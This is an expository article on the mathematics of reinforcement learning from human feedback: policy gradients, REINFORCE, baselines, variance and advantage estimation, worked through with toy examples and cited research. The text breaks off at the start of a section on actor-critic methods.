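# Policy gradients and advantage estimation in reinforcement learning from human feedback

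## Text generation as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. It is trained mostly to predict the next token in text from the internet, which makes it good at continuing documents but less good at answering questions. RLHF comes after this training. It became widely known in 2022 through OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

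The method takes its mathematics from reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that maximize the total reward that follows. What counts as an action is fairly clear in the games and control problems that field developed around, but less clear in text, where researchers treat either a single token or an entire answer as the action. In both cases, the training step multiplies a direction (the change in the model that would make the sampled text more probable) by a number for how good that text was, and most of the disagreement in the field concerns that number.

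### The training loop

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the pipeline into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model to follow users' questions. They then ask people to compare responses to the same prompt, and train a reward model on the comparisons: a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, higher when people would be likelier to prefer the response. The third step is the reinforcement learning itself, which runs as a loop:

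1. Take a prompt from a dataset.
2. Sample a response from the language model, one token at a time.
3. Feed the prompt and the response to the reward model and read off its number.
4. Change the language model's parameters slightly, so that responses with high numbers become more probable and responses with low numbers less so.

The loop then repeats with the updated model. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the language model from before the loop began, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the trained model drifts from it.

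Almost all of the difficulty comes from the fourth step. The reward model's score doesn't show what a better response would look like, or which words in the sampled response led to that score.

### Each token as an action

Reinforcement learning models problems as Markov decision processes. Such a process has states, actions available in each state, a rule for which state comes next, and a numerical reward after each action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action (*RLHF Deciphered*, 2024).

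*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) treats text generation as a Markov decision process. The state $s_t$ is the prompt together with the tokens generated so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model, which gives a probability distribution over the next token. Transitions are deterministic because appending a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The Markov condition holds because the state contains everything generated earlier. A special end token closes the response. The reward is zero at every token except this last one, where it equals $R(x,y)$, the reward model's score for the complete response $y$ to the prompt $x$.

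Take the prompt "Is 7 prime?" and the three-token response "Yes", "definitely", end. Suppose that the policy gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.5 each as the first token. After "Yes" it gives "definitely" 0.75 and "obviously" 0.25. After "No" it always continues with "sorry", and the end token always comes third. Suppose also that the people who compared responses disliked being told that something is obvious. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of each complete response:

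| Response | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes definitely | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 1.0 |
| Yes obviously | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.2 |
| No sorry | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0 |

### Return, value and advantage

The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the response:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Discounting matters for a robot that runs indefinitely. Lambert notes that language model implementations usually set $\gamma$ to 1, so that the reward at the end of the response counts in full for every token. In the "Yes definitely" example, the return is therefore 1.0 from all three steps.

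Three further quantities are averages of that return:

- The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the current policy generates the rest.
- The action-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with the current policy generating the rest.
- The advantage is the difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$: how much better things look after this particular token than they did before it.

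After "Yes" the expected return is 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8, and after "No" it is 0. Before any token, then, it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. Along the response "Yes definitely" the quantities run as follows:

| State | Next token | V | Q | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 7 prime? | Yes | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Is 7 prime? Yes | definitely | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Is 7 prime? Yes definitely | end | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

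The reward arrives with the end token, but that token has an advantage of zero because there was nothing left to decide. In the response "Yes obviously", the first token has an advantage of +0.4 and the second has −0.6. A response with a lower-than-expected reward can therefore contain a good token, and a training method that uses only the reward cannot distinguish the good token from the bad one with a single sample.

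It follows from the definition that the advantages in every state average to zero when weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Advantages also depend on the policy. If training raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.9, the value of the bare prompt rises to 0.72 and the advantage of "Yes" falls from 0.4 to 0.08, even though the reward model has not changed. One can compute these quantities by hand in the toy example, but nobody can compute them exactly for a real model, and the algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate advantages.

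### The whole response as one action

The other description drops the intermediate states. The state is the prompt, the action is the complete response, and the episode ends with the reward $R(x,y)$. In reinforcement learning, this is called a contextual bandit, after the one-armed bandit in a casino, where each pull of the lever gives one payout. The prompt is the context. Notation often shows which description a paper is using. *From r to Q* (2024), for instance, uses $x$ and $y$ for prompts and whole responses, and $s$ and $a$ when each token is an action.

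Both descriptions give the same expected reward. Averaging over whole responses in the example gives 0.375 × 1.0 + 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4, which is the value of the bare prompt in the token-level table. The general argument is short. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$, so sampling token by token and sampling whole responses amount to the same thing. And since every reward before the last is zero, the rewards along a response sum to $R(x,y)$. Hence

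$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Han and Hu attach one condition, that generation eventually stops, which developers enforce with a maximum length.

The advantages agree too. As a single action, "Yes definitely" has an advantage of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the token advantages in the table, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, also add up to 0.6. They agree in general because transitions are deterministic. Each token's action-value is the value of the state it leads to (plus any reward on the way), so the intermediate values cancel in the sum.

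Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that dividing a response into token-level actions is not worthwhile, because only complete responses receive a true reward and the transitions are deterministic. The problem therefore reduces to one action per prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise describes the lack of unknown dynamics to explore as an advantage of this bandit view, but notes that feedback is sparse, with a single number for the entire response. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues instead that a policy mapping prompts straight to sentences doesn't capture how language models generate text, and that a reward defined on tokens differs substantially from one defined on sentences.

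*AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) shows that with one reward at the end and no further refinements, treating each token as a separate action gives exactly the same gradient estimate as treating the whole response as one action. This corrects Eric Jang's earlier suggestion on a podcast that separate token actions make training noisier. The two estimates differ when tokens have rewards of their own. The whole-response version then credits each token with rewards that arrived before it, which the token could not have influenced, and this adds noise. The token-level framing therefore helps only when there is real information about individual tokens, either from rewards along the way or from a good estimate of V at each prefix, and Jang thinks trustworthy rewards for single tokens are hard to obtain.

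### KL divergence

One kind of token-level reward is nearly always available in RLHF, namely the penalty for moving away from the reference model. It rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

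The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is zero when their distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.25 and "No" 0.75, and the policy gives each 0.5. The log-ratio is log 2 ≈ 0.69 for "Yes" and log(2/3) ≈ −0.41 for "No". Their average under the policy is the divergence at the first token, about 0.14. A single sample can therefore have a negative log-ratio even though the divergence is never negative.

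Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the log-ratio of a response splits into one term per token. Ahmadian and colleagues describe the usual arrangement for token-level training, in which each token receives minus $\beta$ times its own log-ratio, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty, and the end token also receives the reward model's score. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty for "Yes" would be about 0.07. The reward therefore no longer comes only at the end, but the two framings remain equivalent provided that the whole-response reward includes the summed penalty. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) combine the two in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they call their set-up a bandit environment and add a penalty at each token.

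### On-policy and off-policy samples

Expected reward, V, Q and the divergence are all averages over what the current policy would generate. Training is on-policy when the policy being updated generated the responses in the batch, and off-policy when a different policy generated them, such as the same model a few updates earlier.

If the samples come from an older policy, their average reward can differ from the current policy's expected reward. Suppose the older policy gave "Yes" a probability of 0.25, with the later tokens unchanged. The mean reward in a large batch will be about 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, while the current policy's expected reward is 0.4. The standard correction weights each sample by its importance ratio, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The ratio is 2 for responses that begin with "Yes", so the weighted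 mean is about 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

Developers accept off-policy data because generation is slow. A model must sample tokens one at a time, whereas, as Han and Hu point out, a single pass through the network computes the probabilities of all the tokens in a finished response. To save time, developers may reuse a batch for several updates or continue generating text during training. Han and Hu also describe a less obvious source of mismatch, which is that large systems generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the parameters are identical.

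### Why backpropagation stops at the sampled token

Neural networks ordinarily learn by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from a final number, through every intermediate calculation, to the parameters. The policy and the reward model are both neural networks, but backpropagation can't carry a useful gradient from the reward to the policy because the text between them is sampled. If a change in the parameters raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.50 to 0.51 and the random draw stays the same, the sampled token will almost always stay the same too. The reward model then receives the same text and outputs the same number. The derivative along this path is therefore zero, except at the points where the token changes and the reward jumps.

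The expected reward does not have this defect. If $p$ is the probability of "Yes", the expected reward in the example is $0.8p$, a smooth function with a slope of 0.8. But computing it this way requires listing every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ strings of three tokens, and real responses are far longer. Training therefore has to estimate the slope of the expected reward from a handful of samples.

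Some researchers use a differentiable approximation of sampling so that gradients can pass through the tokens. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces each sampled token with a Gumbel-softmax vector and backpropagates from a judge model through it. This vector is a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary that approaches a single token as a temperature setting falls. The judge has a different vocabulary, so the method also needs a table to translate between the two. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes another problem with blends, in models that generate many tokens in parallel. The reward model receives inputs unlike anything in its training data, and the mismatch is greatest where the language model's predictions are least certain.

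RLHF normally treats the reward model's output as a plain number. According to *Backprop-Q* (2018), the estimator it relies on needs only the reward function's output, does not require that function to be differentiable, and works for discrete variables such as tokens.

### Rewards from automatic checkers

If the algorithm needs only a numerical reward, a program can supply it instead of a reward model, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running generated code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Lecture 3* of his course on post-training, Lambert stresses that the algorithms are the same and only the source of the reward differs. Training for the open model Tülu 3 included a small stage with verifiable rewards, on roughly 10,000 prompts, after preference training. DeepSeek R1's training used them on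 a large scale for reasoning problems, then combined them with reward models for general preferences.

Much of the recent evidence about advantage estimation comes from training with checkers instead of reward models, which changes the values and advantages. A checker for "Is 7 prime?" would give 1 to both responses that begin with "Yes" and 0 to the other. The value of the prompt becomes 0.5, the value after "Yes" becomes 1, and "definitely" and "obviously" both have an advantage of zero, so training does not favor the politer word. Lambert adds that developers often weaken or remove the KL penalty in this setting because the policy has less to exploit in a check for correctness than in a reward model's imperfect prediction of human taste.

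## The policy gradient theorem and the REINFORCE algorithm

Training has to estimate the gradient of the expected reward from a few sampled responses, whether the reward comes from a reward model or from a program that checks answers. Calculus makes this possible by rewriting the gradient as an average over samples. Policy gradient methods are algorithms that use this estimate to increase the expected reward.

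### The log-derivative identity

Write $\theta$ for the language model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they define. For a given prompt $x$, the expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, because the reward model outputs the same number for the same text however the policy changes. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

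This is correct but not yet usable. It is a sum over every possible response, and sampling can only estimate a sum in which each term carries the probability of drawing it. The derivative of a logarithm supplies the missing factor. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, it follows that $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, and substituting gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

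The vector $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the score of the response, the direction in parameter space that makes the response more probable. To estimate the gradient, one draws responses from the policy, multiplies each one's score by its reward, and averages the results. The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions approaches the true gradient.

The "Is 7 prime?" example shows this working. A network outputs a raw number for each token, called a logit, before converting these numbers into probabilities. Let $\theta$ be the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No". The probability of "Yes" is then $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, with slope $p(1-p)$, or 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5. The score works out as $1-p = 0.5$ for the two responses that begin with "Yes" and $-p = -0.5$ for "No sorry". Averaging reward times score over the three responses gives

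$$0.375 \times 1.0 \times 0.5 + 0.125 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0 \times (-0.5) = 0.2.$$

Differentiating the expected reward $0.8p$ directly gives the same answer, 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its score is a sum too. Write $u_t = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the score of the token at position $t$. Then

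$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t\Big].$$

This formula multiplies every token's score by the same factor, even for tokens that had nothing to do with the reward. In a robot's decision problem, the probability of a trajectory would also include the state-transition probabilities. These don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient of the logarithm and we don't need to know them.

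### The expected score is zero

Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so raising some of them must lower others. This gives the score an average of zero under the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The same argument applies to the next token after any prefix. In the example, the score is 0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half, so it averages zero. If every response earned a reward of exactly 1, training would move the parameters at random, and the average change would be zero.

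One consequence concerns rewards that arrive before the end of a response, such as the per-token KL penalties. Multiplying out the formula above produces products $r_k u_t$, some of which pair a token with a reward from an earlier position $k < t$. Fix the prefix before token $t$. The earlier reward is now a known number, and averaging over the possible next tokens gives $r_k$ times zero. All such products can go, which leaves each token multiplied by its return:

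$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, u_t\Big].$$

Dropping the rewards that came before a token leaves the mean of the gradient estimate unchanged and usually makes the estimate less noisy. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate the reduction in *The Optimal Token Baseline* for rewards that vary by the same amount at every step. The variance of the multiplier then falls steadily along the response instead of staying at its full level for every token, which about halves the reward noise on average. If the only reward comes at the end, there are no earlier rewards to drop, so the noise stays the same.

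### The policy gradient theorem

Averaging $G_t$ over everything that could follow a given token turns it into the action-value $Q(s_t, a_t)$, by definition. In 1999 Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the resulting formula for any Markov decision process:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

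Here $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ under the policy, with later visits weighted less if there is discounting. They credit earlier work with this expression for processes that run forever, where the aim is a high average reward per step. They added simpler proofs and the case with a designated starting state, which is the one that fits a prompt.

Surprisingly, the gradient in the theorem contains no derivative of $d^{\pi}(s)$. The parameters affect the expected reward by changing both what the model does in each state and which states it reaches. For example, a model that outputs "Yes" more often will more often have to continue from "Yes". The product rule would therefore seem to require a derivative of $d^{\pi}(s)$, which would be very hard to estimate.

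The proof explains why. The value of a state is $V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla V(s) = \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) + \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla Q(s,a).$$

For text without discounting, $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state $s'$. The reward doesn't depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla Q(s,a) = \nabla V(s')$. The gradient of the value at one state is therefore a local term plus the average gradient at the possible next states. We can expand the gradient at each of those states in the same way until the response ends. Starting from the prompt, this gives the policy gradient theorem, which says that the gradient of the value at the prompt is the sum of the local terms at every state, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that state.

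A small calculation shows where the missing effect is counted. Suppose that $\theta$ now raises two logits, that of "Yes" at the first step and that of "definitely" at the second. The probability of "Yes" has a slope of 0.25, and the probability of "definitely" after "Yes" has a slope of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The bare prompt occurs in every response and contributes 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0 = 0.2. The prefix "Yes" occurs in half of them and contributes 0.5 × (0.1875 × 1.0 − 0.1875 × 0.2) = 0.075. The total is 0.275, and differentiating the expected reward directly gives the same result. Raising $\theta$ also makes the prefix "Yes" more common, but the first contribution already includes this effect, because its factor of 0.8 is the value of everything that comes after "Yes".

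The states needed for training can come from running the policy. Sampled responses contain prefixes in the right proportions, so the only derivative to compute is that of the policy, which backpropagation provides.

### REINFORCE

The practical algorithm is older than the theorem. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks whose units produce random outputs, and proposed changing each weight $w$ by

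$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\, \frac{\partial \ln g}{\partial w},$$

where $g$ is the probability of the output that the unit produced, $r$ is the reward, $\alpha$ is a step size and $b$ is a baseline. He called the last factor the characteristic eligibility; it is the score. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". Williams proved that if all weights share one step size, the average update is exactly $\alpha$ times the gradient of the expected reward.

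Sutton and colleagues show that the REINFORCE rule also follows from their theorem. The observed return replaces $Q$, and one sampled action replaces the sum over all actions. The score includes a division by the action's probability, which corrects for the policy sampling some actions more often than others.

Williams also gave a version for episodes of several steps with a single reward at the end, which matches a language model whose response receives one number. It adds up the scores from all the steps and multiplies the sum by $r - b$. Applied to text, the algorithm runs as follows:

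1. Sample a prompt $x$ and generate a response $y$ from the current policy.
2. Obtain the reward $R(x,y)$.
3. Compute the log-probability of every token in $y$ and backpropagate to get the summed score $\sum_t u_t$.
4. Update the parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y) - b\big) \sum_t u_t$.
5. Discard the response and start again with the new parameters.

In practice, step 4 averages over a batch of responses. Step 5 matters because the derivation assumes the responses come from the policy whose gradient it computes.

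Williams acknowledged that his theorem concerns the average update and doesn't guarantee convergence to even a local maximum. In one simple two-action version that other researchers had already analyzed, the average movement is always toward the better action, but the learner eventually settles on one action forever, and it may be the worse one. He compared this to a random walk that drifts in one direction but may still hit the barrier at the other end. He also reported that REINFORCE was generally very slow even when it succeeded, especially the episodic version, because it spreads credit or blame evenly over all the earlier steps. Seven years later, Sutton and colleagues wrote that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with value functions and had attracted relatively little attention.

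### What a baseline does

Williams's rule subtracts a number $b$ from the reward. Because the expected score is zero, this doesn't change the average update:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] - b\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] = \nabla J(\theta).$$

The middle step takes $b$ outside the expectation, so $b$ must not depend on the sampled response. At the token level, the baseline may depend on the prefix but not on the token about to be sampled. If $b$ were the response's own reward, every update would be zero. The baseline may use the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, as Han and Hu point out, because the policy generates those independently. The proof also needs samples from the policy being trained or an exact correction by importance ratios. Otherwise, it can fail.

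The baseline does change the variance of the estimate, sometimes greatly. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards 11 and 10, and the policy chooses each with probability 0.5. The parameter is again the difference between the two logits. If $p$ is the probability of the first response, the expected reward is $10 + p$ and the true gradient is $p(1-p) = 0.25$. The scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so a single sample without a baseline gives an estimate of either 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 or 10 × (−0.5) = −5.

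These two numbers average to 0.25, but one is 22 times the true value and the other has the wrong sign, since both rewards are positive and the algorithm reinforces whichever response it draws. The variance is $5.25^2 \approx 27.56$. The standard error of an average over $n$ samples is $\sqrt{\text{variance}/n}$, so reducing it to 0.25, the size of the gradient, takes 27.56 / 0.0625 ≈ 441 samples. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the rewards changes the first response's estimate to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second's to (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. The variance is then zero, so one sample is enough.

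Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, identified the baseline as a control variate, an older statistical technique. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity, one subtracts a second quantity that varies with the first and has a known average, so that the fluctuations they share cancel. Here the second quantity is $b$ times the score, which has an average of zero.

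### The baseline with the least variance

Williams's analysis offered no way to choose between baselines. He reported only that experiments left no doubt about the benefit of an adaptive one, such as a running average of recent rewards. The best constant baseline for a prompt follows from a few lines of algebra. Write $U$ for the summed score of a response and $\|U\|^2$ for its squared length, which adds up the squares over all the parameters. The variance of the estimate, also summed over parameters, is

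$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\, \|U\|^2\big] - \|\nabla J\|^2.$$

The baseline affects only the first term. Setting its derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)\|U\|^2] = 0$, and so

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\, \|U\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|U\|^2\big]}.$$

This is a weighted average of the rewards, with more weight on responses with larger scores. Any other baseline $b$ adds $(b - b^*)^2\, \mathbb{E}[\|U\|^2]$ to the variance. Greensmith and colleagues derived the optimal baseline for a more general setting, in which the learner sees only part of the state, and found that the extra variance is again a weighted squared distance from the optimum. They also showed that the average reward, a common choice of baseline, can be suboptimal.

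The two-response example shows the gap once the policy has a preference. Suppose that training has raised the probability of the first response to 0.9. The value of the prompt is now 10.9, the scores are 0.1 and −0.9, and the true gradient is 0.09. The optimal baseline is

$$b^* = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01 \times 11 + 0.1 \times 0.81 \times 10}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81} = 10.1.$$

| Probability of first response | Baseline | Estimate if first | Estimate if second | Variance |
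|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 5.5 | −5 | 27.56 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 (value and optimum) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none | 1.1 | −9 | 9.18 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 (value) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 10.1 (optimum) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The optimal baseline has moved toward the unlikely response's reward, while the value has moved away from it. When the policy samples an improbable response, the score is large and multiplies any error in the baseline. Here the squared score of the second response is 81 times that of the first.

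Even so, using the value as the baseline cuts the variance from 9.18 to 0.058, and the number of samples needed for a standard error of 0.09 from 1,134 to 8. The optimal baseline removes the small variance that remains, but it reaches exactly zero only because this example has two responses, one parameter and fixed rewards, so a single number can make both possible estimates equal. The value and the optimal baseline are the same whenever the size of the score is unrelated to the reward, as when both responses have a probability of 0.5.

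### Why the advantage is the natural weight

With $V(s_t)$ as the baseline at every token, the multiplier is $G_t - V(s_t)$. Its average over what might follow the token is $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$, the advantage, so the policy gradient can also take the form

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(s_t, a_t)\, u_t\Big].$$

The multiplier now has a sensible sign for each token, not just on average. Tokens that raise the expected reward become more probable, and those that lower it become less probable. For "Yes definitely", plain REINFORCE multiplies all three token scores by 1.0, whereas using the advantages multiplies them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

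Subtracting $V$ from the observed return is not yet the same as knowing the advantage. The difference is visible in the gradient for the first token of "Is 7 prime?", where the true value is 0.2. The table gives the estimate that each possible response would produce, depending on what multiplies the first token's score:

| Multiplier | Yes definitely | Yes obviously | No sorry | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
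| Reward | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.055 |
| Reward − V | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.015 |
| Advantage | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

All three have the correct mean. In the second row, the update lowers the probability of "Yes" whenever "obviously" comes next, even though "Yes" was a good choice. No baseline can remove this noise, because it comes from a later decision that is still unknown when the first token is sampled. Removing it requires an estimate of $Q$, usually from a learned critic, and if that estimate is wrong, the gradient is biased.

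Sutton and colleagues arrived at the advantage through function approximation. Their main new result gave conditions under which a learned approximation can replace $Q$ without changing the gradient. One condition is that the derivative of the approximation with respect to its own weights equals the policy's score. For the policies they worked through, a function that meets this condition averages zero over the actions in every state. The advantage has this property and $Q$ does not, so they concluded that such a function is better understood as an approximation of the advantage. The expected gradient depends only on the relative values of the actions in each state, so it does not change if one adds any function of the state to the approximation. The choice of this added function strongly affects the variance, however, and they recommended using the best available estimate of $V$.

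### Baselines that depend on the action

The proof above fails if the baseline depends on the sampled action. To make the estimator unbiased again, one can subtract $b(s,a)$ times the score and add back the expectation of that product under the policy, computed exactly over all actions.

In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Tucker and colleagues questioned whether such baselines help. One reason for doubt is that making the baseline depend on the action as well as the state can reduce only the variance that comes from the choice of action in each state. The gradient estimate also varies with the states visited and everything that happens after the action.

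In the "Is 7 prime?" example, a baseline that depends on the chosen token gives no improvement over $V$. Suppose we use the true $Q$ of the first token as its baseline and add back the exact average, 0.2. "Yes definitely" then gives (1.0 − 0.8) × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.3, "Yes obviously" gives −0.1 and "No sorry" gives 0.2, the same estimates as with $V$. All of the remaining variance comes from the second token, and no baseline for the first token can reduce it. Other problems may benefit more, but a long response has thousands of later tokens, and their noise probably matters more there than the choice of any single token.

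### Variance in long responses

Longer responses add noise to the REINFORCE estimate even with a single bounded reward, and *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the expected squared norm of the token score is at most some constant $C$ at every position, the variance of the estimate for a response of $H$ tokens is at most $CH$. The bound is linear because each token score has mean zero given the tokens before it. Scores at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, and the expected squared norm of their sum is the sum of their expected squared norms. Standard bounds for problems in which rewards accumulate at every step grow with the cube of the length. The actual variance may grow more slowly than the linear bound. If it does grow linearly and the true gradient stays about the same size, a response ten times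 as long needs about ten times as many samples for the same relative precision.

Li and colleagues return to the optimal baseline with this problem in mind. They report training runs on mathematics that go well for hundreds of steps before the gradient suddenly surges and performance collapses, and attribute much of this to variance. Averaging the rewards of a group of responses gives each the same weight, although their squared scores differ widely. The formula for $b^*$ would correct this, but it uses one number for the entire response. Their optimal token baseline has a separate value at each position:

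$$B_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G_t\, W_t]}{\mathbb{E}[W_t]}, \qquad W_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \|u_j\|^2.$$

The weight $W_t$, which they call realized energy, is the total squared score of a response up to position $t$.

This is the minimum of a simplified problem. The exact optimum also contains products of the scores at every pair of positions, and estimating them would mean storing a vector as large as the model for each token. The paper replaces these products with a single term by assuming that gradients at different positions point in broadly similar directions. It also assumes that responses to the same prompt will have similar amounts of energy in their remaining tokens, so that only the energy so far matters. The paper's own measurements fit this second assumption poorly. Of four responses plotted from one group, the one with the most energy at token 100 had the least by token 600.

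Even the squared scores are expensive, since each would need its own backward pass through the network. The authors therefore use a substitute that depends only on the probabilities the model has already computed:

$$\hat{w}_t = 1 - 2\,\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2,$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This is the squared length of the gradient with respect to the logits. It is near zero for a token the model was almost sure of and large for an unlikely one. In the two-response example at 0.9, it comes to 0.02 for the first response and 1.62 for the second, the same ratio of 81 as the true squared scores, so it leads to the same baseline of 10.1. For a full network, the substitution holds well at the last layer and rests on an assumption about the layers below.

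The experiments trained two open Alibaba Qwen models on mathematics problems with automatic checkers. On the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 30.3% with the token baseline. It reached 25.3% with GRPO and 24.4% with RLOO, which both use unweighted averages of a group's rewards. A single energy-weighted baseline for the whole response did almost as well, at 30.1%, but on the 2024 problems it reached only 33.1%, against 37.3% for the token baseline. The paper also reports that its method performed about as well with groups of 4 responses as with groups of 32, and that the smaller groups cut the number of generated tokens by roughly two thirds. The percentages are the best scores from each run, so they partly reflect which runs avoided collapse.

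In practice, the expectations in $B_t$ are estimated by averages over a small group, which introduces bias because each response contributes to its own baseline. Li and colleagues describe this bias as negligible and of order $1/N$ for a group of $N$, but it is not always small. In the two-response example at 0.9, with groups of four, the true gradient is 0.09, but the weighted baseline gives an average estimate of about 0.026 and a plain group mean gives 0.068. An improbable response has so much weight that it pulls the baseline almost to its own reward and cancels most of its own update. The weights in real responses add up over thousands of tokens and are probably less uneven, but the example suggests that some of the added stability could come from smaller steps.

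Unlike $V$, the token baseline is also the same for all responses in the group at a given position, whether their reasoning so far is sound or has already gone wrong. With one reward at the end, each response's $G_t$ is the same at every position, so only the baseline's weights change from token to token. Distinguishing sound reasoning from flawed reasoning requires an estimate of the value at each prefix.

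## Advantage estimation and clipped updates in simulated control

Much of the work on estimating value at intermediate states comes from robotics. A simulated robot takes hundreds of small actions before it falls over, and the episode's total reward contains little information about which of them caused the fall. Between 2015 and 2017, John Schulman and colleagues, first at Berkeley and then at OpenAI, published three papers on this problem that led to PPO, the algorithm OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. One paper covers how to estimate the advantage of each action, and the other two cover how far to change the policy based on those estimates.

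### The critic and the one-step residual

An actor-critic method trains two models together. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts the value function. The critic learns by regression. After each batch, training moves its prediction for every visited state closer to the return that followed.

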